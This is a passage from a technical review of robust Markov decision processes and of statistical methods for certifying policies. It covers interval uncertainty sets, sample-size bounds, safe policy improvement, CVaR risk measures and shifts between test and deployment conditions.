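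The usual construction, which Schnitzer and colleagues review, gives each transition probability its own interval. The number of draws from state s under action a that lead to a particular next state s′ is a binomial count, so the planner can use any sound binomial interval, such as Clopper-Pearson. If the data contain no draws for a state-action pair, its intervals run from 0 to 1. The set consists of all kernels whose probabilities lie within their intervals, and the resulting model is an interval MDP. Because the set is (s,a)-rectangular, robust value iteration can solve the interval MDP.

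Any of these intervals may miss the true probability. There are up to S²A intervals for S states and A actions, so the planner gives each one an error level of δ/(S²A). The probability that at least one interval misses is at most the sum of these levels, which is at most δ. Therefore, all the intervals contain their true probabilities, and the true kernel is in the set, with probability at least 1 − δ.

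In the machine example, the operator chooses each day between running the machine and servicing it, and now has records of 1,000 days of each action. Only two probabilities are unknown, so at δ = 0.05 each interval has an error level of 0.025.

| Action | Days the machine survived | Interval for the survival probability | Estimated value | Robust value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Run | 960 of 1,000 | 0.944 to 0.973 | 7.35 | 6.6 |
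| Service | 965 of 1,000 | 0.950 to 0.977 | 6.84 | 6.2 |

The robust policy is now to run the machine. The robust policy was to service the machine under the wider range assumed earlier, which was 0.90 to 0.98 for running.

### One bound for every policy

If the true kernel P is in the set U, then every policy π satisfies

min over Q in U of v(π, Q) ≤ v(π, P),

because the minimum over a set can't exceed the value at one of its members. The condition that P is in U doesn't involve π. With probability at least 1 − δ, the robust value is therefore a lower bound on the true value for all policies together.

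The guarantee holds even if the planner uses the same data to choose the policy. It fails only if the set misses the true kernel, which is already determined when the planner picks a policy. *Efficient Solution and Learning of Robust Factored MDPs* (Schnitzer, Abate and Parker, 2025) states this result for the policy that robust planning returns. In the machine example, the operator can say with 95 percent confidence that always running is worth at least 6.6 and always servicing at least 6.2, and can compute a similar bound for any mixture of the two.

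The guarantee depends on how the planner decides to stop collecting data. *Robust Anytime Learning of Markov Decision Processes* (Suilen, Parker and colleagues, 2022) describes a procedure that computes a robust policy and collects more data if the policy's worst case doesn't meet a threshold. Stopping the first time the policy meets the threshold can break the guarantee, as with the repeated intervals described earlier, unless the intervals hold at all sample sizes at once.

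Suilen and colleagues also propose intervals that start from a prior guess and can widen again if new data conflict with that guess. The intervals adapt when the true probabilities change, but they lack the 1 − δ guarantee. A planner can still use them to find a policy and then certify it by another method.

### The cost of covering every policy

By Hoeffding's inequality, an interval of ±w with error level δ′ takes

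N = ln(2/δ′) / (2w²)

draws. An MDP with 100 states and 10 actions has 100,000 transition probabilities, so at δ = 0.05 each interval has an error level of 0.0000005. With w = 0.01, that takes about 76,000 draws per state-action pair, or 76 million in all. By the earlier calculation, estimating one policy's failure probability to within 0.01 takes about 18,400 rollouts, whatever the number of states.

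Most of the difference comes from having to sample 1,000 state-action pairs separately. Dividing δ among 100,000 intervals only raises the number of draws per estimate by a factor of about four.

The 76 million are single transitions, while the 18,400 are whole rollouts. If each rollout lasts 100 steps, 18,400 rollouts contain 1.8 million transitions, about a fortieth of 76 million. Beyond about 4,100 steps per rollout, testing one policy would take more transitions than learning the whole set. Rollouts are often easier to obtain than single transitions, though.

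The precision also differs. An error of 0.01 in each transition probability can produce a much larger error in a policy's value. If all 100 next states are equally likely, each has an estimated probability of 0.01, with an interval from 0 to 0.02. Nature can then move half of the total probability from the better states to the worse ones.

Tighter sets reduce this problem. After 76,000 draws, Clopper-Pearson intervals for these probabilities are only about ±0.002 wide, and nature can move about 0.09. The planner can also bound the L1 distance from the estimated distribution, with a formula that Schnitzer and colleagues quote:

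d = √( 2[ ln(2^S − 2) + ln(1/δ′) ] / N ), with δ′ = δ/(SA).

This gives 0.046, so nature can move only 0.023 of the probability mass. But it can do this at every step, and the effects add up over a run, so the robust value may be far below the true value even with 76 million draws.

In return, the set covers more policies than anyone could test separately. For example, an MDP with 100 states and 10 actions has 10¹⁰⁰ stationary deterministic policies.

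### Savings from shared parameters

Many models have far fewer unknowns than transitions. If the only unknown is the probability that a robot's wheels slip, and this is the same everywhere, every draw helps estimate that probability. About 18,400 draws are then enough to estimate it to within 0.01, even with 1,000 state-action pairs.

Pooling the draws like this requires the transitions to have exactly the same formula. Schnitzer and colleagues also combine data from transitions with different formulas that share parameters. In their example, a Mars rover communicates over two unreliable channels. The probability that a message gets through is

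v₁θ₁ + v₂θ₂,

where θ₁ and θ₂ are the unknown reliabilities of the channels, and the known weights v₁ and v₂ depend on the rover's position. An interval for this probability at one position limits the possible pairs (θ₁, θ₂) to a strip. The planner keeps only the pairs that lie in the strips for all positions.

The same two parameters affect every state, so the set of kernels is no longer rectangular. The planner can replace it with a larger rectangular set and keep the guarantee, for example by recomputing the interval for each transition probability using only the parameter values that remain possible. In their experiments, Schnitzer and colleagues drew 100,000 runs from each model and computed 99.9 percent confidence bounds on the value of its truly optimal policy.

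| Model | Transitions | Unknown parameters | Bounds from pooling alone | Bounds from shared parameters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Betting game | 111,678 | 2 | 14.4 to 65.3 | 25.8 to 28.7 |
| Aircraft collision avoidance | 73,033 | 6 | 0.67 to 0.81 | 0.72 to 0.77 |
| Mars rover | 1,003,861 | 6 | 0 to 0.80 | 0.49 to 0.52 |

For the rover, pooling alone gave a lower bound of 0, which any policy meets. The better bounds took 115 seconds to compute instead of 92.

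The guarantee now depends on the formulas being correct. If they are wrong, there may be no parameter values that fit all the intervals. If they are correct, this happens with probability at most δ, so failing to find any such values is evidence that the formulas are wrong. Finding values that fit doesn't prove the formulas right, because many wrong models can fit wide intervals.

### Savings from independent components

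In a factored MDP, the state consists of several components, and the next value of each depends on only a few components. A ring of ten computers, each either working or broken, has 1,024 states and about a million transition probabilities for each action. If the chance that a computer works at the next step depends only on its own state and those of its two neighbours, there are eight cases for each computer and only 80 unknown probabilities. Each draw also gives ten outcomes, one for each computer.

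At δ = 0.05, estimating the 80 probabilities to within ±0.01 takes about 320,000 draws, spread evenly over the states. A planner who ignored the structure and estimated every transition to the same accuracy would need about 90 million.

Planning becomes harder because the probability of a next state is now a product of uncertain probabilities. Schnitzer and colleagues prove that, when each component's set is a polytope, the worst case always combines corners of these sets. The number of combinations can grow exponentially, so they propose a faster method that replaces each product of two probabilities with four linear inequalities. In seven test models, this method gave the same robust values as the exact method, to the two decimal places reported. A cruder method, which gives each product its own interval, was off by 8 to 36 percent.

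In an aircraft collision-avoidance task, a planner that ignored the structure reached a particular guarantee after a million runs, while 60,000 runs were enough for the same guarantee with the factored model and the four inequalities.

### Picking the best of many tested policies

Testing many policies and keeping the best one can make its test result almost useless. Suppose 100 policies each have a 1 percent chance of failing on any run, and a tester runs each policy 1,000 times. Each policy fails ten times on average, but there is a 64 percent chance that the policy with the fewest failures has failed three times or fewer.

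If a policy fails four times or fewer, the exact 95 percent upper bound is below the true rate of 0.01 and is therefore wrong. This happens only about 3 percent of the time for a policy chosen in advance, but about 95 percent of the time for the best of the 100, because the tester has chosen the policy that was luckiest in the test.

The same problem affects a planner who treats the estimated kernel as the true one. Finding the best policy for that kernel amounts to comparing all 10¹⁰⁰ deterministic policies on the same data, so the chosen policy's computed value tends to exceed its true value.

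One remedy is to test the winner on new runs. These runs did not influence the choice, so the usual bound is valid. In 1,000 new runs the winner will typically fail about ten times, which gives an upper bound of about 0.017 on its failure probability.

The tester can instead divide δ among the candidates, as in the earlier method that tests many randomly picked policies. With 100 policies and δ = 0.05, three failures in 1,000 runs then give an upper bound of about 0.014 on the failure probability. The number of runs each policy needs grows only with the logarithm of the number of candidates. To pass a limit of 0.003 without a failure, each of the 100 policies needs 2,530 runs, compared with 998 if δ is not divided. But every candidate needs its own runs, so the tester cannot use this method when there are very many candidates.

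A learned set of kernels avoids the problem because its guarantee covers all policies at once. The planner can also use the set to find a good policy and then test that policy with new rollouts. In the example with 100 states, 18,400 test rollouts of 100 steps each add only about 2 percent to the 76 million draws and may give a much tighter bound.

### Improving on a policy already in use

A company that already uses one policy, the baseline, may want to switch only if a new policy is at least as good. One approach is to switch if the new policy's worst case is better than the baseline's best case. Petrik, Chow and Ghavamzadeh (2016), in *Safe Policy Improvement by Minimizing Robust Baseline Regret*, argue that this approach is too cautious because it evaluates the two policies under different kernels.

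Suppose a delivery van has to cross a bridge that is open with an unknown probability between 0.5 and 0.9. If the van gets across, the baseline earns 10 and the new policy earns 11. The new policy's worst case is 5.5 and the baseline's best case is 9, so the cautious rule rejects the new policy. It would even reject the baseline as a replacement for itself. But the probability is the same for both policies, so the new one earns at least 0.5 more on average.

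Petrik and colleagues therefore look for the policy that attains

max over π of [ min over P in U of ( v(π, P) − v(π_B, P) ) ],

where π_B is the baseline. The baseline itself scores 0, so the best score is never negative. If the true kernel is in the set, the resulting policy is at least as good as the baseline. It can follow the baseline in states where the data are poor and depart from it where they are good.

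The best policy may have to randomise even if the set is (s,a)-rectangular. An example in the paper has two possible kernels and two candidate policies.

| Policy | Value under kernel 1 | Value under kernel 2 | Gain over the baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 2 | 1 | 0 under both |
| First candidate | 3 | 1 | 1 or 0 |
| Second candidate | 2 | 2 | 0 or 1 |
| Fair coin between the candidates | 2.5 | 1.5 | 0.5 under both |

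Ordinary robust planning would choose the second candidate, whose worst case is 2. But neither candidate alone is sure to beat the baseline, while the coin toss gains 0.5 on average whichever kernel is true.

Finding the policy with the largest guaranteed gain is NP-hard, and so is computing the guaranteed gain of a given policy. The worst case must use the same kernel for both policies, and a change that hurts the new policy may hurt the baseline too. The problem becomes easy if the planner knows the baseline's transitions exactly, perhaps because the company has used it for years. The baseline's value is then a constant, and the task reduces to ordinary robust planning. For other cases, Petrik and colleagues give an approximate algorithm, which did much better than the cautious rule in their experiments when the model was uncertain.

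### Certifying a policy across sampled environments

A drone may face different wind conditions every day, and each day's conditions produce a different kernel. *Certifiably Robust Policies for Uncertain Parametric Environments* uses one set of sampled environments to plan a policy and another to check it. This applies the remedy of testing on fresh data to environments instead of runs.

The certification uses both kinds of calculation. In each of 300 verification environments, the method learns an interval MDP from sample runs and computes the policy's robust value. The lowest of these values becomes the performance level claimed for the policy. The certification must still determine how often a new environment would give a lower value.

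If the 300 values were exact, the zero-failure rule would limit the probability of falling below the lowest value to at most 1 − 0.01^(1/300), or about 0.015, at 99 percent confidence. But each learned lower bound has a 1 in 10,000 chance of being wrong, so the method allows for a few wrong ones, which raises this limit to 0.027.

For the drone, the promised level was a 0.71 probability of reaching its goal without a crash. In 1,000 new environments, the policy fell short of this level only 0.3 percent of the time. The result involves three separate probabilities:

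- In an environment that meets the promised level, a flight may still fail with probability up to 0.29.
- A new environment falls below the promised level with probability at most 0.027.
- The whole statement may be wrong with probability at most 0.01, because the samples were misleading.

The planner can guarantee a higher performance level by ignoring the worst verification environments, but this raises the risk bound. Ignoring five of them raises it from 0.027 to 0.052, and ignoring ten raises it to 0.075. These bounds assume that new environments come from the same distribution as the sampled ones.

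### The least data needed to learn a policy

The interval method isn't the most efficient way to find a good policy. Chi, Chen and Wei (2025), in *Statistical and Algorithmic Foundations of Reinforcement Learning*, give the number of draws from a generative model that the best methods need. To find a policy whose value is within ε of the best possible in every state, they need about

SA / ((1 − γ)³ε²)

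draws, leaving out constants and logarithms. No method can do better on the hardest MDPs. Estimating the value of one policy in every state takes about S/((1 − γ)³ε²), which is smaller by a factor of A. With 100 states, 10 actions, γ = 0.9 and ε = 0.1, the formulas give 100 million and 10 million. Chen and colleagues note that researchers have settled such limits only very recently, and not yet for every kind of MDP.

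Apart from logarithmic factors, the number of draws needed per state-action pair doesn't depend on the number of states. Finding a good policy therefore doesn't require an accurate estimate of every transition probability. The result guarantees a policy close to the best one, but the best policy's value is unknown, so the planner still needs a test or a learned set to show that the policy it found meets a threshold.

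#### Robust policies and total variation

Researchers have asked the same question about robust policies. The total variation distance between two distributions is the amount of probability one has to move to turn one into the other. If nature may move up to σ at each state-action pair, finding a policy whose robust value is within ε of the best takes about

SA / ((1 − γ)² max{1 − γ, σ} ε²)

draws, and a matching lower bound shows that this is optimal. When σ is smaller than 1 − γ, the formula is the same as for ordinary planning. When σ is larger, the robust problem needs fewer samples by a factor of σ/(1 − γ). At γ = 0.99 and σ = 0.2, it needs a twentieth as many.

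Nature can send the agent to the worst state with probability σ at every step, which limits how much better any other state can be. With rewards between 0 and 1, the robust values of two states differ by at most 1/(1 − γ(1 − σ)). At γ = 0.99 and σ = 0.2 this bound is about 4.8, while ordinary values can differ by up to 100. Errors in estimating the next state therefore matter less in robust planning than in ordinary planning, even though the robust planner has to prepare for many kernels.

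#### Chi-squared sets

The advantage doesn't extend to every kind of set. Chi and colleagues report that robust learning can be much harder than ordinary learning when the set uses the chi-squared divergence, depending on its radius. For distributions p and a nominal p₀, this divergence is

Σ (p(s′) − p₀(s′))² / p₀(s′), with the sum over s′.

Sampling can become difficult when the worst case depends strongly on the exact probability of a rare event, which a planner may not see even once in several thousand draws. For example, if a breakdown has a nominal probability of 0.0001, a radius of 0.1 lets nature raise it to about 0.0033, which is 33 times as high. If the nominal probability is 0, nature can't raise it at all. A total variation set, by contrast, lets nature add the same amount of probability in both cases. The best possible sample counts are still unknown for many other kinds of set.

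#### Long-run average reward

Yang, Chen and Chi (2026), in *Robust Average-Reward Markov Decision Processes*, study total variation sets when the planner cares about the average reward per step in the long run. The difficulty depends on the "span", which measures how much the starting state can change the total reward relative to the long-run average. Let H₀ be the span for the best policy under the nominal kernel, and H the span for the best robust policy. Apart from constants and logarithms, the number of draws is SA/ε² times

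- min{H₀, H} if ε is above about σH₀,
- min{H₀, H} + σH² if ε is smaller.

In the first case, the planner can ignore the uncertainty set and still find a good enough robust policy, because uncertainty lowers the best average reward by at most σH₀. In the second case, robustness can increase the factor substantially, for example from 20 to 60 when σ = 0.1 and both spans equal 20.

The discounted result seems to show the opposite because it assumes the same radius at every state-action pair, while Yang and colleagues allow some pairs to have smaller radii. If all the radii equal σ, nature can always send the agent to the worst state with probability σ, so H is at most 1/σ and the extra term σH² is at most H.

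In all these results on robust learning, the samples come from the nominal kernel and the radius of the uncertainty set is an input. More samples give a better estimate of the set's centre but don't make the set smaller. They also can't show whether the kernel the policy will face lies in the set.

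## Rare harm by chance and rare harm from a wrong model

Robust planning guards against a wrong kernel, but not necessarily against rare disasters. It still averages over chance outcomes, so the policy with the best worst-case value may end in disaster once in a hundred runs if the other runs make up for the loss. A test of expected value can pass such a policy for the same reason.

### Disasters that an average can absorb

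In the earlier vehicle example, the robust planner compared crash rates and chose the long route. Suppose it maximises profit instead. A safe trip earns 100 on the short route and 95 on the long one, and a crash costs 300. The crash rate could be as high as 0.01 on the short route and 0.002 on the long one.

The worst-case expected profit is 100 − 0.01 × 300 = 97 for the short route and 95 − 0.002 × 300 = 94.4 for the long one. Robust planning now picks the short route, although its crash rate may be more than three times the limit of 0.003. It would pick the long route only if a crash cost more than 625. A test of whether the expected profit is above 96 should also pass the short route, even at a crash rate of 0.01.

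Both answers are right if 300 covers all the harm a crash does, but they are wrong for an operator who has to keep crashes below 0.003 whatever the profit. *On the Fundamental Limitations of Dual Static CVaR Decompositions* (Godbout and Durand, 2025) gives the example of planning a surgeon's path to an organ. The shortest path may run too close to an artery, and the average result over all operations can look good even when a few go badly.

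### Failure as an objective or a constraint

One remedy is a constraint: the planner maximises the worst-case reward among the policies whose worst-case failure probability is at most c. In the example, a limit of 0.003 rules out the short route and leaves the long one. The planner could instead minimise the worst-case failure probability itself, but this ignores everything else the operator wants. Keeping the vehicle in the depot would then be optimal, because it would never crash.

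Constraints make planning harder. Ganguly and Ghosh (2025), in *Provably Efficient Sample Complexity for Robust Constrained MDP*, study runs of H steps in which a second total, such as safety points, must reach a threshold in the worst case. They prove that the best policy may need memory even when the uncertainty set is rectangular. An agent that has already collected enough points can take a riskier last step, but the current state may not show how many it has. They therefore expand the state to include the number of points still needed.

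When the policy has memory, it also matters whether the kernel is chosen once in advance or again at every step. Ganguly and Ghosh give a policy that barely meets the constraint when the kernel is chosen once, but violates it when the kernel is chosen at every step.

Their algorithm needs about SAH⁵/ε² draws from a generative model, ignoring logarithmic factors, to keep the constraint violation within ε. It also earns nearly as much as any policy that meets the threshold on every possible run. This comparison is of little use for rare failures, because if a failure costs 1 and the limit is 0.003, a single failure breaks the limit for that run, and the comparison covers only policies that can never fail. The algorithm also needs too many draws, since ε has to be well below 0.003. With ε = 0.001, ten steps and 100 state-action pairs, the formula gives 10¹³ draws. The method is better suited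 to costs that build up gradually, such as fuel.

### Conditional value at risk

Another remedy is to score a policy by its worst runs. The conditional value at risk (CVaR) at level α is the mean result of the worst fraction α of runs. At α = 1 it is the ordinary mean, and as α approaches 0 it approaches the worst possible result. For a random cost Z, Chow, Tamar and colleagues (2015), in *Risk-Sensitive and Robust Decision-Making*, define it as

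CVaR_α(Z) = min over w of { w + E[ max(Z − w, 0) ] / α }.

The minimum is at the value at risk, the cost w that separates the worst fraction α from the rest. *Policy Validation*, a textbook chapter from 2022, lists both the fifth percentile and the mean of the results below it as alternatives to the overall mean. The percentile alone can miss disasters. For example, if 1 percent of trips end in a crash, the trip at the fifth percentile does not end in a crash.

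CVaR does count the crashes. At a crash rate of 0.01, the worst 5 percent of trips on the short route consist of all the crashes, each with a result of −200, and ordinary trips that make up the other 4 percent. Their mean is

[ 0.01 × (−200) + 0.04 × 100 ] / 0.05 = 40.

#### The dual form

CVaR is also a worst case over models. Suppose outcome i has probability pᵢ and result zᵢ. Each alternative model gives outcome i a probability qᵢ from 0 to pᵢ/α, with the qᵢ adding up to 1. CVaR is the worst mean result among these models.

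Nature's best strategy is to raise the worst outcome to its limit, then the next worst, and so on until it has no probability left to assign. Any other choice moves probability from a worse outcome to a better one. Nature divides the original probabilities by α and stops when the total reaches 1, so the outcomes it has used had a total probability of α to begin with. (It may use only part of the last one.) These outcomes are the worst fraction α of runs, and pᵢ/α is the share of outcome i within that fraction. The mean under nature's probabilities is therefore the mean of the worst fraction α:

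CVaR_α = worst value of Σ qᵢzᵢ, over all q with 0 ≤ qᵢ ≤ pᵢ/α and Σ qᵢ = 1.

If a failure costs 1, has probability p, and nothing else costs anything, nature can raise its probability to p/α, or to 1 if p/α is larger. The CVaR of the cost is then

min(1, p/α).

For p = 0.003 and α = 0.05, this is 0.06. Caution about rare bad runs and caution about a wrong model are equivalent in one sense, because the average over the worst 5 percent of runs under a trusted model equals the ordinary average under the worst model in which no outcome is more than 20 times as likely as under the trusted model.

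#### Choosing the level

The choice of α can reverse the ranking of two policies. The table uses the highest crash rate the operator considers possible on each route.

| Route | Crash rate | Mean profit | CVaR at α = 0.05 | CVaR at α = 0.001 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short | 0.01 | 97 | 40 | −200 |
| Long | 0.002 | 94.4 | 83 | −205 |

At α = 0.05 the long route is far better. At α = 0.001 the short route is better again, because the worst 0.1 percent of trips are all crashes on both routes. CVaR then depends on how bad a crash is, not on how often crashes happen. CVaR can distinguish between two failure rates only if α is larger than at least one of them.

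When there is only one kind of failure and nothing else matters, CVaR provides no information beyond the failure probability p. Capping CVaR at 0.06 with α = 0.05 is the same as capping p at 0.003. CVaR is more useful when failures range in severity from a scratched door to a death.

The table combines both kinds of caution because it shows the tail of the outcome distribution under the worst crash rate in the set. *Robust Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning with Conditional Value-at-Risk* (2024) studies this combination for MDPs with rectangular sets.

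### Where the match breaks over many steps

Chow and colleagues prove that the CVaR of a run's total reward in an MDP is again a worst case over models. Nature may change the transition probabilities at every step, but the product of the ratios of new to old probabilities along any run can't exceed 1/α. If nature doubles the probability of one bad step, the product over the rest of that run can't exceed 1/(2α).

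The set of kernels isn't rectangular because all the steps share one limit. Grand-Clément shows that nature's choice at each step may also depend on the run's whole history. Robust value iteration on the original states therefore doesn't solve this problem.

A planner can get a rectangular set by applying CVaR separately at every step, to the value of the next state. This "nested" CVaR lets nature multiply probabilities by up to 1/α at every step, and robust value iteration can handle it. But the result can differ greatly from applying CVaR once to the whole run. In the earlier example, failure requires five bad steps in a row, each with probability 0.1. With α = 0.1, CVaR over the whole run raises the failure probability from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10,000. Nested CVaR raises the probability of each bad step to 1, so failure becomes certain.

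If a single draw decided the outcome and the overall probability were still 1 in 100,000, nested CVaR would give 1 in 10,000 too. Two policies with identical distributions of results can therefore get very different scores, depending on how chance is spread over the steps. Grand-Clément notes that, under fairly general assumptions, the mean and the worst possible result are the only measures in the standard "coherent" class that avoid this problem when applied step by step. An analyst who wants to limit harm in the worst 5 percent of runs shouldn't expect nested CVaR at 5 percent to do that.

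#### An error in planning with CVaR

The match with a worst case over models holds for a fixed policy. Chow and colleagues also proposed finding the best policy by adding the current level α to the state. At each step, nature divides its factor among the next states, and the agent picks the best action for each combination of state and level. Many researchers adopted this method, but Hau, Delage and colleagues (2023) proved in *On Dynamic Programming Decompositions of Static Risk Measures in Markov Decision Processes* that it can give the wrong answer, however finely the planner divides the levels.

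A small example shows the error. A run lasts one step and starts in state A or B with equal probability. State B gives a reward of 10. In state A, the agent can take a reward of 5 or toss a fair coin for 20 or nothing. With α = 0.5, both choices have a CVaR of 5. If the agent takes the 5, the worst half of the runs are those that start in A. If it tosses the coin, the worst half consists of the runs that receive nothing and half of the runs that receive 10. Choosing between the two actions at random also gives a CVaR of 5.

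The method gives 6.67 because it lets the agent's action in A depend on how much weight nature puts on A. If nature puts all its weight on A, the agent tosses the coin, which is worth 10 on average. If nature puts half its weight on A, the agent takes the 5. Nature's best choice is to put two thirds of its weight on A, which gives 2/3 × 5 + 1/3 × 10 = 6.67. A real agent can't see these weights, so it must choose one way of acting in A.

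The error is dangerous because it makes the worst runs look better than they are. Godbout and Durand also give an MDP in which no single policy based on the state and the current risk level is optimal for every starting level. They recommend training a separate policy for each risk level that matters. Hau and colleagues point out that an older approach, which includes the reward collected so far in the state, doesn't have this error. However, it needs a continuous range of extra states, and many researchers consider it too slow.

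### When deployment differs from the test

Counting failures in test runs avoids the problem with averages, but it assumes that the test runs come from the same distribution as the runs after deployment. Bishop and Povyakalo (2016), in *Deriving a frequentist conservative confidence bound for probability of failure per demand*, note that the safety standard IEC 61508 states this assumption explicitly. Their main example is software that shuts down a nuclear reactor in an emergency. Engineers at the British power station Sizewell B ran such a system through 5,000 simulated emergencies to support a claimed failure probability of 0.001. The claim requires each type of emergency to be as common in the tests as in operation.

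#### Conditions that become more common

Let p(x) be the probability of condition x in the test, p′(x) its probability in deployment, and f(x) the probability of failure under x. If no condition is more than κ times as common in deployment as in the test, then

Σ p′(x) f(x) ≤ κ Σ p(x) f(x) = κp.

This is the CVaR bound with κ = 1/α. If a test with error level δ gives the upper bound p, then the bound κp holds with the same error level, provided the assumption about κ is correct.

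If κ is known, more testing can make up for it. To show that the crash rate stays below 0.003 even if dangerous conditions become three times as common, the operator has to show a rate below 0.001 in the test. That takes 2,995 trips without a crash instead of 998.

The factor κ can be large when some condition is rare in the test. Bishop and Povyakalo give an example with 3,000 tests of five types and no failures. If the types are as common in operation as in the tests, the failure probability is below about 0.001 with 95 percent confidence. Only six of the tests, a share of 0.002, were of the rarest type. If this share rises to 0.102 in operation, κ is 51 and the bound becomes 0.051. An exact calculation gives 0.040, because six tests without a failure show only that the failure rate for that type is below 0.39, and 0.102 × 0.39 ≈ 0.040.

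Adding 300 tests of the rarest type, a tenth of the original number, lowers the bound to about 0.0023 for any shift of this size. Adding 300 tests of every type restores the original 0.001. An operator who can list the rare conditions in advance can therefore protect against such shifts with relatively few extra tests.

#### Small changes at every step

A different bound applies if the transition probabilities themselves change. Suppose that at every step, in every state, the probabilities in deployment differ from those in the test by at most η in total variation. One can then imagine drawing a test run and a deployment run together, so that at each step the two go to the same next state with probability at least 1 − η. Over H steps, the probability that they ever separate is at most Hη. If they never separate, they either both fail or both succeed. The failure probability in deployment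 is therefore at most

p + Hη.

The bound is nearly exact in the worst case, where nature moves η of the probability straight to failure at every step.

| Difference between test and deployment | Bound on the failure probability, for p = 0.003 and H = 100 |
|---|---|
| No condition more than twice as common | 0.006 |
| No condition more than ten times as common | 0.03 |
| Transitions shift by up to 0.00001 per step | 0.004 |
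| Transitions shift by up to 0.0001 per step | 0.013 |
| Transitions shift by up to 0.001 per step | 0.103 |

A shift of one in 10,000 at each step can more than quadruple the failure probability. More testing can't make up for this as it can for κ. Even if a million test runs brought p down to almost 0, the bound for η = 0.0001 would still be 0.01.

### Simulators that leave something out

*Policy Validation* describes an aircraft collision-avoidance policy whose safety depends on the accuracy of its model. The policy tells the aircraft when to climb or descend, and its designers assumed that the aircraft could change its vertical speed by up to 1 m/s every second. If the true limit is 0.25 m/s, the aircraft takes longer to get out of the way, and the risk of collision is much higher from some starting positions. If the limit is 1.25 m/s, the policy is slightly safer than expected. The chapter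 recommends evaluating a policy in several models, including more detailed ones than the model used for planning.

A simulator may also omit a variable that matters, such as the wear on a vehicle's brakes. The real probability of stopping in time then depends on how often the vehicle has braked before, so the real system isn't an MDP with the simulator's states. Wang, Si and colleagues (2025), in *On the Foundation of Distributionally Robust Reinforcement Learning*, suggest modelling such a system as an opponent whose choices can depend on the whole history. They show that for (s,a)-rectangular sets this extra freedom doesn't change the best robust value. So although these sets are pessimistic, their robust guarantee also covers hidden variables such as brake wear, provided that the probabilities at every step stay within the set.

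### Choosing the size of the set

An analyst who has a model can get a tighter bound than the general p + Hη by computing the tested policy's worst-case failure probability over a set of kernels around the simulator's. This bound can be much lower if a small shift does little harm in most states. But it covers only shifts inside the set, and the analyst can't tell from test runs in the simulator how large the set should be, because those runs all come from the simulator's kernel.

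Wang and colleagues describe the choice as a balance, because a set that is too small leaves out changes that the policy will meet, and one that is too large makes it prepare for unrealistic changes. Xu and Mannor, in *The Robustness-Performance Tradeoff in Markov Decision Processes*, complain that planners often choose the set by an ad hoc rule, although the policy depends heavily on the set. They propose computing a range of policies, from the best under the nominal model to the best in the worst case, and letting the decision maker choose. In their machine maintenance example, where only the running costs are uncertain, the most cautious policy costs about 12 percent more than the nominal one if the nominal costs are right, and about 12 percent less in the worst case. If the transition probabilities are uncertain too, the best compromise may have to use the history of the process as well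 as its current state.

The operator can also turn the question round and ask how large a shift the tested policy can tolerate. Suppose a test in a simulator shows a crash rate below 0.001 for trips of 100 steps, and the limit is 0.003. The general bound then allows a shift of

η = (0.003 − 0.001)/100 = 0.00002

per step. The operator still has to show that the real shift is no larger than this, which is very hard to do with data. By the rule of three, ruling out a single unexpected outcome with probability 0.00002 takes about 150,000 real draws from just one state and action. The same number of transitions would make up 1,500 real trips, and 998 real trips without a crash are enough to show directly that the rate is below 0.003. So the simulator saves real trips only if the operator has other reasons to trust it, such as well-understood physics, or if a robust evaluation shows that the policy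 can tolerate much larger shifts.

### States and features that the tests never include

States that are rare in training or testing can become common in deployment. *Sample Complexity of Distributionally Robust Off-Dynamics Reinforcement Learning with Online Interaction* (He, Liu and colleagues, 2025) studies an agent that can learn only by running policies in its training environment. In an ordinary MDP, a state that the agent almost never reaches has little effect on the value, so the agent can ignore it. In a robust MDP, the worst kernel may lead there often. The paper measures this mismatch by a "supremal visitation ratio" and proves that learning can become exponentially hard if the ratio has no upper limit. A generative model avoids this difficulty because the learner can sample transitions from the rare state directly.

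CVaR and sets based on the KL divergence, like chi-squared sets, can't give positive probability to a transition that the nominal kernel rules out. A total variation set can, but only if the transition leads to a state in the model. If the model has no state for a flooded road, no kernel in any of these sets can lead to one.

The planner can add a single state for everything that the model leaves out, count it as a failure, and let nature send the agent there with probability up to η at every step. This raises the worst-case failure probability of every policy by up to Hη. The total failure probability becomes more realistic, but the added state hardly helps the planner choose between policies, except by favouring those with shorter runs. The planner also has to guess η.

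The mismatch is greatest when a policy responds to something that only the tests contain. Suppose every test is run on a track with radio beacons, and the vehicle drives slowly whenever it detects one. A policy trained on the same track may have learned to rely on the beacons without anyone intending it. The vehicle may then pass the test with no crashes but crash often on ordinary roads.

The policy is fixed, and the verdict is correct for trips with beacons. But trips without beacons have probability 0 in the test and probability 1 in deployment, so κ is infinite, and the test can't bound the failure probability below 1. Robust evaluation doesn't help if every state in the model includes a beacon. If the model also has states without beacons, the analyst can query the policy in those states, as Pranger and colleagues do, and include its actions in the calculation.

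The operator can also remove the difference by switching off the beacons in some of the tests and counting only those runs towards the bound for ordinary roads. This works only for differences that the operator has noticed. To remove unnoticed differences as well, the operator can draw the test runs at random from ordinary trips, without any signal that the policy could detect.
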